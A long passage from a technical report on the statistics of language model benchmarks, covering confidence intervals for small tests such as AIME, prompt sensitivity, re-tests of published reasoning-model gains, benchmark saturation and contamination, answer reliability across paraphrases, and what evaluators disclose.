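The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation that thirty results are often too few for this approximation. They generated results for simulated models with known accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, was also unreliable.

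Bowyer and colleagues call this a fairly catastrophic failure. That seems overstated for 100 questions, where the interval is only slightly too narrow on average, but it is fair for a strong model on AIME. A model with a true accuracy of 97% will answer all 30 questions correctly in 40% of runs. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true accuracy. A 95% interval therefore contains the true accuracy only about 60% of the time.

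The fault lies in calculating the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval avoids this by working through the possible true accuracies. It keeps those for which the observed score would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that each true accuracy implies. For an observed share *p̂* and *z* = 1.96, the result is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2Q} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{Q} + \frac{z^2}{4Q^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{Q}}$$

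| Correct answers | Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 30 | 76.7 | 61.5 to 91.8 | 59.1 to 88.2 |
| 29 of 30 | 96.7 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 |
| 30 of 30 | 100 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 |
| 191 of 198 | 96.5 | 93.9 to 99.0 | 92.9 to 98.3 |
| 495 of 500 | 99.0 | 98.1 to 99.9 | 97.7 to 99.6 |

The choice of method matters a great deal for a perfect AIME score and very little for the larger tests.

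Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which is just as easy to calculate. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *S* correct answers out of *Q*, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *Q* − *S*. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the 95% interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. If A solves 27 AIME questions and B solves 23, that probability is about 90%, assuming we had no opinion beforehand. The lead would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test, which readers often take to mean that the models are equal. The Bayesian probability is more useful to someone who has to pick one.

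Both intervals assume one answer per question. When a model is run several times, its answers to the same question form a group, as translations of the same question do in MGSM. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that accounted for such groups was reliable at every sample size.

Paired comparisons on small tests have the same weakness. Suppose A solves four AIME questions that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. The paired formula puts the lead at 2.1 standard errors, which looks significant. It is not significant under the sign test, because two equally good models that disagreed on four questions would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, all favoring the same model. With one run per model, a lead of fewer than six questions (20 points) can therefore never be significant on AIME.

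A test can still need many repetitions when its problems are too hard to solve by luck. AIME answers are nearly impossible to guess, yet its scores are the noisiest of the four benchmarks. Wang accepts that one success is enough for a famous open problem, but the test provides no information before that success. Once several models solve some of the problems some of the time, ordinary statistics apply again.

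### A prompt that hurts only some models

A statistical test of two scores takes the prompt as given. Whether a different prompt would change the order depends on whether it affects the models equally. In this invented example, three models take a test with three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 costs every model 3 points | Prompt 3 costs only A 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 89 | 89 |
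| B | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| C | 88 | 85 | 88 |

With prompt 2, all the scores are lower, but A still leads B by two points. With prompt 3, B leads A by one. The part of a prompt's effect that differs between models is the model-by-prompt interaction. For A and B, it is the change in A's lead:

$$(92 - 90) - (89 - 90) = 3$$

A prompt can therefore change scores a lot without changing the models' ranking, and a prompt with a small average effect can reverse the ranking. Prompt 3 lowers the three models' average score by only one point.

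Interactions between model and prompt are hard to measure because they depend on four noisy scores, one for each model with each prompt. On GPQA Diamond, the two larger DeepSeek models had run-to-run noise of 2.3 points. Four such scores give the interaction a standard error of 4.6 points, so an interaction of 3 points would be too small to detect reliably from single runs. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 19 runs of each model with each prompt, and the result would apply only to those 198 questions.

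In Jang and colleagues' GSM8K results, the ranking of two models appears to reverse with the wording of the instruction. Qwen 2.5-7B beat Qwen 2.5-3B by 88.3% to 79.1% when the instruction was a question, but the smaller model led by 84.3% to 82.5% when it was an exclamation. The gap between the models shifted by 11 points, more than five standard errors, so run-to-run noise is a very unlikely cause. But these are single runs, and a grading fault could have produced the same pattern.

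Prompt changes most clearly affect models differently when the models are of different kinds. For example, a chat template helps instruction-tuned models and hurts Qwen's base models. For models of the same kind, the evidence is mixed. Single prompt edits often reordered the open models in Brittlebench, while Hua and colleagues' ranking on MATH barely changed across templates. Noise alone will also reorder closely matched models, so counting reversals overstates the prompt's effect on the ranking unless the study also measures how often the order changes when the prompt stays the same.

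### Published gains, tested again

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested small reasoning models whose developers had reported progress on AIME 2024. Many of the developers had trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. The re-test used ten seeds per model and the same software for all. The original DeepSeek model averaged 28.7%.

| Further-trained model | AIME 2024 | Gain over the original | Standard error of the gain | Gain on AIME 2025 |
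|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

(The standard errors are calculated from the published spread across seeds and cover only run-to-run noise.)

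The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME, but those gains vanished in the re-test. Light-R1, which started from the 7B DeepSeek model, also gained only 0.7 points. DeepScaleR's gain held on both exams, and Hochlehnert and colleagues count it as the only robust improvement in this group.

Their conclusions about STILL-3 and FastCuRL are harsher than their numbers support. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, although its gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. They also wrote that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, although its gain there is 2.3 standard errors. A baseline score that was too low may explain part of this discrepancy. Zhu and colleagues measured the original model at 31.2% over 64 runs. If that is closer to the truth, every AIME 2024 gain in the table is about 2.5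 points too large. STILL-3's gain would then be within the range of chance, while FastCuRL's and DeepScaleR's would probably still be real.

The paper's opening chart is misleading. It presents none of the new models as significantly better than the original, based on a comparison of their averages with the range of the original model's individual runs. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so an average can lie inside that range and still be a clear improvement. The paper's text, which makes an exception for DeepScaleR, is more accurate.

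Gains from other starting points were larger. LIMR and Oat-Zero, two models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, far more than chance would produce. On AIME 2025 their scores changed by −0.9 and 0.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning the developers had tuned their methods to familiar tests. That is plausible, but the 2025 exam was also much harder for these models. The starting model scored only 8.7% on it, so there were probably fewer questions that a slightly better model could newly solve. A 10-point gain on 30 questions is three more correct answers, and another 30 questions might not include three of the same kind.

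Models trained to imitate the written solutions of stronger models did best. Compared with the ordinary Qwen 2.5-7B chat model, OpenThinker gained 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025, and s1.1 gained 6.7 and 13.7. Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, also scored about 16 points higher than its base model on both exams.

Whether a model is better can also depend on how many attempts it gets. In a separate analysis, DeepScaleR led the original model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question, but by only 0.2 points when a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. On that exam, training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For s1.1, the lead grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten.

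### Are rankings more stable than scores?

The order of the models may still be reliable despite these doubts about their scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist whose work is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He starts with image recognition, where accuracy varied a lot between sets of images, even similar ones, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Researchers even built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the main models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking, rather than the scores.

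Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for the 1.5B DeepSeek model and nine of its descendants allow a small test of this for AIME. The ten models scored 7 points lower on average on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the rank correlation between the two exams is 0.85, and DeepScaleR and FastCuRL came first and second on both. This supports Hardt and suggests that the developers' progress came from more than tuning to the 2024 questions.

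Among the five versions of Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, LIMR ranked first on AIME 2024 and last on AIME 2025. But all five scored between 7.8% and 10.7% on AIME 2025, about as close together as five equally good models would be after ten runs each. A ranking is stable only when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise, because noise can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

Hardt doubts that language model rankings are as stable as those of image models. Developers of image models all trained on the same data, but language models learn from huge collections of web text that differ from company to company. One model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test, which Hardt compares to a weaker student cramming for an exam. In rankings that combine many tests, adding a weak model can also change the order of the best ones.

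His remedy is to train every model on the same material before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a version that needs almost no extra data. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

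Before this preparation, the published scores of models fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points above the base model's. Afterwards, most of that lead disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek's distilled model kept a consistent lead. The model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, also became more similar.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. They have good evidence that the gains are easy to obtain, but weaker evidence that they come from familiarity, because the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and may improve the base model's reasoning. In a separate test, models did almost as well on MATH-500 questions kept out of the preparation as on those used in it, so they had not simply memorised answers, but either familiarity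 or better reasoning could explain that result. The score without preparation is also the relevant one for someone choosing a model to use as it is.

### What is left to compare near the top

Recent models score so high on these tests that a better model has little room to show a lead. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led OpenRouter's GPQA Diamond leaderboard with 96.5%, missing seven questions. Several providers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, had a median of 93.3% on AIME 2025, or two wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the AIME 2024 questions even when Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text using one of their layouts. Small models already score high on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 94.1% on MATH-500 for the 7B DeepSeek model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 97.9% of Kutakh's sample of original GSM8K problems.

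Under the sign test, one model can be significantly better than another only if it correctly answers at least six questions that the other gets wrong. So if a model gets five or fewer questions wrong, no single run of any other model can be significantly better.

| Benchmark | Six questions, in points | Score at which no rival can be significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 20.0 | 83.3 |
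| GPQA Diamond | 3.0 | 97.5 |
| MATH-500 | 1.2 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 99.6 |

Another model would have to solve at least six of the seven GPQA questions that Gemini 4 Argon missed, and make no new mistakes, to beat its score by a statistically significant margin in one run. Repeated runs can show that one model solves these particular questions more reliably, but they can't show much about other questions when the models differ on so few.

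Some of the remaining questions may have a wrong reference answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors, which could mean up to 26 of the 1,319 test questions. A model that scores 97.9% on the full test gets about 28 wrong, so most of those could be faults in the answer key. Above that level, a model can gain points by repeating the key's mistakes, which is easiest if it has memorised them. The same errors hardly affect a comparison between models that score 60% and 70%, because both lose about the same number of points to them.

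Leaked questions are a problem at every level. If a model can solve a share *a* of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share *ℓ* of the rest, it scores

$$s = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

With *a* at 80% and *ℓ* at 20%, the score is 84%. On MATH-500 the model would beat an equally able rival by 20 questions. This lead would be highly significant in a paired test, and correctly so, because chance did not cause it. But no statistical test of the scores can distinguish memory from skill. Doing so requires new questions, so a lead on an AIME held after both models finished training is stronger evidence of skill than the same lead on GSM8K.

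The four tests still distinguish well between weaker models. GSM8K can separate models with a few billion parameters, which scored between about 70% and 90% in Jang and colleagues' tests. MATH-500 can show whether training has improved a small base model, where the gains are often 10 points or more. GPQA Diamond remains useful for models that score well below 90%, if the evaluator averages several runs. For the strongest models, a lead of one or two points on any of the four is almost no evidence of which model is better.

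AIME is the only one of the four with a regular supply of new questions, but one year's questions are too few to separate models with similar scores. With paired comparisons and ten runs per model, combining three years (90 questions) lowers the smallest detectable lead from 11 points to between 6 and 7, but the older exams are the most likely to have leaked. The 2027 set will have 15 questions instead of the usual 30 because the MAA has dropped the second exam date. With one unpaired run per model, the smallest reliably detectable lead will be about 43 points, compared with 30 for a full set.

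## What does a score from a single prompt tell us?

A score from a single prompt measures how often a model answers a particular set of questions correctly with that prompt. Readers often take it as a measure of how the model will do for ordinary users, how well it can do with a good prompt, or how reliable each answer is. Each of these needs its own measure, and the results can differ widely even when all the measurements are done correctly.

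### Five measures from one small table

In this invented example, a model answers five questions once under each of four prompts (1 means correct):

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 60% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator could report any of five numbers:

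| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under one stated prompt (here prompt 1) | 60% |
| Average over the four prompts | 55% |
| Best prompt | 80% |
| Worst prompt | 40% |
| Share of questions right every time | 20% |

The last number, the share of questions solved under every prompt, can never exceed the worst prompt's score. It is lower here because prompts 3 and 4 each lead to a correct answer on a question where the other doesn't, so only question 1 is solved every time. The share of questions solved under at least one prompt is 100%, although no single prompt scores above 80%.

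### Which one should an evaluator report?

Giving every model the same stated prompt makes a test easy to repeat and keeps any model from benefiting from extra tuning. Epoch AI considers a standard set-up usually sufficient for comparing models. The main objection is that the same prompt may suit one model better than another. Chat templates, for example, suit chat models better than base models. The order of the answer options can also favour one model. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Depending on the order of the options, Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 3.1-70B could look almost equal (70.5% and 69.5%) or 12 points apart (75% and 63%).

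Using each model's best prompt makes sense if the aim is to show what the model can do, since a skilled user would also look for a good prompt. But the score then depends on how hard the evaluator searched, and on luck. Models with similar best scores can also have very different worst scores. On AGIEval, a collection of human exams, Yi-1.5-34B and Llama 3-70B had best scores of 71.1% and 72.4%, but worst scores of 60.6% and 68.8%.

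Most users do not tune their prompts, so an average over many prompts may describe their experience better. But nobody knows exactly which prompts users write, and an average that gives equal weight to every template an evaluator can think of may not describe any real group of users.

A model's worst score across prompts matters to someone who cannot control how questions are worded, but a single bad prompt can determine it. Nalbandyan and colleagues tried ten prompts, and one sharply lowered every model's score on the two multiple-choice tests. They called this a curious phenomenon and left that prompt out of their analysis. The drop is not very surprising, because the prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, which prevents an ordinary model from working through the problem. Including that prompt would have made every model's worst score much lower.

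The share of questions a model answers correctly every time is useful to people who rely on each answer, for example in an automated process that nobody checks. This share falls as the evaluator adds prompts or runs, so it means little unless we know how many were used. An error in one version of a question can also make every model fail that question.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates a score

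If an evaluator tries several prompts and reports the highest score, the result will be too high even if the prompts are equally good. Suppose each prompt gives the true accuracy plus random noise with a standard deviation *σ*. The highest of *P* such scores is on average above the true accuracy by

$$c_P\,\sigma$$

where *c* grows slowly with the number of prompts. Run-to-run noise on AIME is about 6 points for a small reasoning model, or 1.5 points after averaging 16 runs.

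| Prompts tried | *c* | Expected inflation, one run each | Expected inflation, 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

A developer who tries twelve prompts on AIME and publishes the best score can therefore expect to gain about ten points from luck alone. That gain would look like a real lead over rivals who used one prompt each.

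Running the winning prompt again and reporting only the new runs removes this kind of luck. But the prompt may happen to suit those questions, so it is safer to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another.

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models to test how much the choice of questions matters. They used greedy decoding and five random samples of questions from GSM8K and from MMLU. With 200 GSM8K questions per sample, the same prompt came first in two samples only 20% to 30% of the time. The full rankings were much more alike, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.91, because bad prompts are easy to recognise even though the good ones score too close together for 200 questions to separate them.

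Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus one standard error, which penalises prompts whose results vary between samples. They write that this consistently matched or beat the simple average on GSM8K, but in their table it did better in three of nine cases, equally well in four and worse in two.

The GSM8K scores also look too low. Qwen 2.5-7B scored between 23% and 35% with the selected prompts, while Jang and colleagues measured more than 80% for the same model. Either many of the 20 prompts stopped the model from working through the questions, or the grading program missed many correct answers. The ranking may therefore depend largely on which prompts avoided these problems.

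### Testing many prompts

Instead of choosing one prompt, an evaluator can define a set of acceptable prompts, draw a sample from it and report how the scores vary. Three projects have done this on a large scale:

| | ReliableEval | DOVE | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 100 random draws | over 6,500 versions of each question | 10 written by hand |
| What changes | wording and layout | wording, option labels, separators, option order, worked examples | wording and place of the question; option order and random seed separately |
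| Models | 5 large ones | 5 with 1 to 8 billion parameters | 9 with 7 to 405 billion parameters |
| Use of the four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond | none | MATH, the source of MATH-500 |

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) give a four-step recipe in *RELIABLEEVAL*. The evaluator first sets a margin of error and a confidence level (they suggest 1 point and 90%), then defines which changes to the prompt are allowed. Third, the evaluator runs one reference model, preferably a cheap one, on about 100 of the allowed prompts and finds the smallest number of prompts whose average score reliably falls within the margin. Finally, the evaluator tests every model with that many random prompts and publishes the spread of scores along with the average. If the budget is too small for this, the evaluator can use a wider margin.

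The published averages and variances for GPQA Diamond are enough to estimate how many prompts each model needs. The calculation uses the rule that *Evaluation is All You Need* gives for the number of runs, with prompts in place of runs.

| Model | Average over prompts | Standard deviation between prompts | Prompts needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 47 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 2.0 | 11 |
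| GPT-4o | 41 | 3.0 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 38 | 3.2 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 7.1 | 138 |

Lior and colleagues conclude that even the best models are substantially sensitive to the prompt, but their results don't show this for four of the five models. The small DeepSeek reasoning models had run-to-run noise of 2.3 to 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond with the prompt unchanged, and a small change to a prompt can alter answers much as a new seed does. Only DeepSeek-V3's scores varied across prompts by clearly more than that. Its average was 29%, barely above blind guessing, so some prompts probably led to answers that the grading program could not read.

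The recipe has two technical weaknesses. It treats the 100 sampled prompts as the full set of possible prompts, so the number it recommends can never exceed 100, although DeepSeek-V3 would need about 138. It also requires the estimated variance to be within 0.01 of the true variance, but the largest variance on GPQA Diamond is 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would meet that requirement.

Using one reference model to set the number of prompts for all the others is also risky. The 27 prompts that Llama 3.3-70B needs would leave a margin of about 2.3 points for DeepSeek-V3. An evaluator can calculate each model's spread after the main test and add prompts where it is too large.

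By October 2026, other researchers had begun to use the method. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave 17 models up to ten wordings of each of 222 questions, which came to 2,131 prompts per model.

*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, is a public collection of about 250 million answers to multiple-choice questions. It uses 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, asked with combinations of 13 wordings, 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators, 6 option orders and 2 options for the number of worked examples. The most extreme result was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where the score of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt.

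Poor wording is unlikely to explain a score of 1% when guessing would earn about 25%, but the order of the answer options could. One of the option orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with an order that always puts the correct answer last. Wording alone had a smaller effect. Mistral's best and worst wordings were 8 points apart when Habba and colleagues averaged over everything else.

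They also compared the original prompt for MMLU with the average over all prompts that included worked examples. With the original prompt, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of 57 subjects. With a randomly chosen prompt, it would do so in about nine. The original prompt therefore seems to suit Mistral, and a score from that prompt alone would overstate how well the model does with other reasonable prompts.

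DOVE also found that picking the best wording, the best label and so on separately worked better than picking the complete prompt with the highest observed score. Each part appears in many prompts, so its average score contains much less noise than the score of one complete prompt. Picking the highest-scoring complete prompt, though simpler, became reliable only after tens of millions of answers.

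Of the three projects, SCORE comes closest to separating the effect of prompts from random noise, because it also repeated the tests with different random seeds. On MATH, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 2.0 to 7.9 points across ten prompts and 0.8 to 3.4 points across five seeds, depending on the model. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so seed noise alone would produce a gap of roughly 1 to 4.5 points across ten prompts. The prompts therefore seem to have had some effect, but that effect includes more than wording, because only some of them asked the model to work step by step.

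Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how often two prompts led to the same final answer, right or wrong. No model exceeded 69.8% on MATH. When only the seed changed, the highest rate was 74.6%, so most of this inconsistency can arise without any change to the prompt. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since Qwen2-7B had low accuracy but was the most consistent model across seeds on both multiple-choice tests.

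### More prompts or more runs?

An evaluator who can afford 64 runs might use one prompt 64 times, 64 prompts once each, or something in between. To find the best split for estimating the average over prompts, write the score of run *r* under prompt *j* as

$$Y_{jr} = \mu + a_j + e_{jr}$$

Here *μ* is the average over all acceptable prompts, *a* is the effect of the particular prompt, and *e* is run-to-run noise. Averaging *R* runs of one prompt divides the variance of the noise by *R* but leaves the prompt's effect unchanged. Averaging *P* prompts then divides both parts by *P*:

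$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{PR}$$

The second part depends only on the total number of runs, *PR*. If that total is fixed, only the first part can shrink, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The best choice is therefore one run for each of as many prompts as possible. For example, suppose run-to-run noise on AIME is 6 points and the effects of prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points:

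| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4.00 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

An evaluator who runs one prompt 64 times would calculate a standard error of 0.75 points. That is correct for accuracy under that prompt, but the standard error is almost three times as large if the score is meant to represent other prompts too. Dividing the same number of runs among four prompts gives most of the reduction in error that more prompts can provide, with no extra computation.

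An evaluator who runs each prompt only once cannot separate the prompt's effect from noise, because both contribute to the same score. Separating them requires at least two runs per prompt. For example, if single runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of 16 runs has a noise variance of 36/16 = 2.25. If the averages for four prompts have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, their variance is 6.25. Subtracting the noise leaves 4 for the prompts, or a standard deviation of 2 points, though an estimate from only four prompts is very rough.

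The other drawback is that someone has to write each prompt and check that it asks for the same thing. If this costs as much as *c* runs, the total cost is *P*(*c* + *R*), and the variance for a given budget is lowest when

$$R = \sqrt{c}\;\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}$$

If preparing a prompt takes as many resources as four runs, the best number of runs per prompt in this example is 6 (2 × 6/2).

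These calculations cover only the 30 questions in the test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how to decide when more runs stop being worthwhile if the score should also hold for other questions. The evaluator runs 100 questions ten times each, then chooses a number of runs *K* so that the average variance within a question, divided by *K*, is much smaller than the variance between questions. For the smallest DeepSeek model on AIME, the two variances are about equal, so averaging 16 runs reduces the within-question variance to about a sixteenth of the between-question variance. Further runs are more useful in a paired comparison of two models.

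### When every answer has to be right

A model with a high average score can still often fail someone who needs every answer to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

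Most of this fall is simple arithmetic. If a model has a chance *p* of being right each time and its errors are independent, the chance that *k* answers are all right is

$$p^k$$

With *p* between 96% and 98%, four answers would all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The result therefore shows how quickly small error rates add up, not that close variants are especially hard for these models.

The questions are also unusual for easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Some models were therefore already known to struggle with these questions and might be much more reliable on ordinary ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors have little bearing on the text-only benchmarks in this report.

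For mathematics, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured reliability across paraphrased questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The models answered with greedy decoding. These are some of the results on 989 GSM8K questions:

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right at least once | Right every time |
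|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 95.4 | 90.5 | 97.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 96.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 84.9 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 87.1 | 22.2 |

(The paper also has a second set of values for the last column, with 87.2% for GPT-4.1, but that value contradicts other results. It would leave 9.3% of the questions with mixed results. Across all questions, 5.3% of GPT-4.1's results differed from the more common result for the same question. The less common result would then have to make up 57% of the answers to the mixed questions, which is impossible.)

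Faghih and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to knowledge that models have but do not reliably retrieve. Some of the gap may come from flawed paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrases meant the same as the originals in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the dataset, so as many as 8% may not. The averages for models as different as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-0.6B fell by almost the same amount, 4.3 and 4.4 points, as one would expect if a few percent of the paraphrases had changed the problem. A single flawed paraphrase always prevents a question from being right on every version, but it rarely changes the majority result. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.6%, when each question was scored by the majority of its versions.

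Despite these problems, measuring reliability can reveal improvements that we would miss if we only checked whether a model ever solves a problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared how well two models, Luna and Sol, diagnosed the causes of faults, with three tries per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model, depending on the method. But the share solved every time was roughly 26 to 36 points higher, mostly because the share solved on only some tries fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

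### What evaluators disclose

Readers can judge a score only if the evaluator discloses how it was produced, and many researchers do not report even its statistical uncertainty. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

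This figure covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so we can't use it to estimate how often developers report uncertainty when they release a model. Practice may also have improved since 2024. Most papers had one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that two people reviewed, agreement across all questions was moderate (kappa 0.52). Even so, the true share is very unlikely to be near half. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty for all main scores, checking the program that extracts answers, and including reworded versions of questions. They credit the original GSM8K paper with reporting several runs and their standard deviations.

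Some public leaderboards do better by printing an interval next to each score. Scale AI's *Frontier Leaderboards* (2025) does this for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and lets models share a rank. In April 2025 the leader scored 18.81 ± 1.47, and the next four models, with scores from 9.15 to 7.22, shared second place. Each model's rank appears to be one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

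This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. The models at 9.15 ± 1.09 and 7.22 ± 0.98 share a rank because their intervals overlap slightly, but the difference of 1.93 points is significant, at 2.6 times its unpaired standard error of 0.75. A shared rank therefore does not mean that two models are equally good. The interval widths match the binomial formula for about 2,700 questions, so the intervals appear to cover the choice of questions and the randomness of one run, but not the choice of prompt.

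By late 2026, the information available about scores still varied a good deal. OpenRouter's GPQA Diamond leaderboard shows standard deviations, and Kelly and colleagues published 95% confidence intervals for the gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. Epoch AI found that developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent tests, even though evaluators use different templates, which is some reassurance that developers have not inflated these scores much by choosing favorable prompts.

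Even when results on one benchmark agree, the test still needs to be described. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. The missing problems could therefore change a score more than most changes in wording do.

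### A complete score report

The invented report below contains what a reader needs to interpret a GPQA Diamond score, repeat the test and compare the result with another model's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version and date, developer's own API, high reasoning effort |
| Questions | all 198 in GPQA Diamond, with options shuffled in every run |
| Prompts | four templates, chosen before the test and published in full; no system message |
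| Settings | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, limit of 64,000 tokens |
| Runs | eight per prompt with different seeds, 32 in total |
| Grading | program reads the letter on the last line; 0.4% of outputs had no readable answer and counted as wrong |
| Failed requests | repeated until they succeeded |
| Score under prompt 1, the main prompt | 84.1% |
| Average over the four prompts | 83.6% |
| Worst and best prompt | 83.0% and 84.3% |
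| Right in all 32 answers | 105 questions (53%) |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 1.8 points |
| Standard error of the average, same questions | 0.35 points |
| Standard error of the average, including the choice of questions | 1.95 points |
| Data | every output and its grade, for each question |

The four prompt averages were 84.1%, 83.0%, 84.3% and 83.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points (1.8/√8), so the test found no clear effect of the prompt. The standard error of the mean across the four prompts is 0.35 points (0.7/√4).

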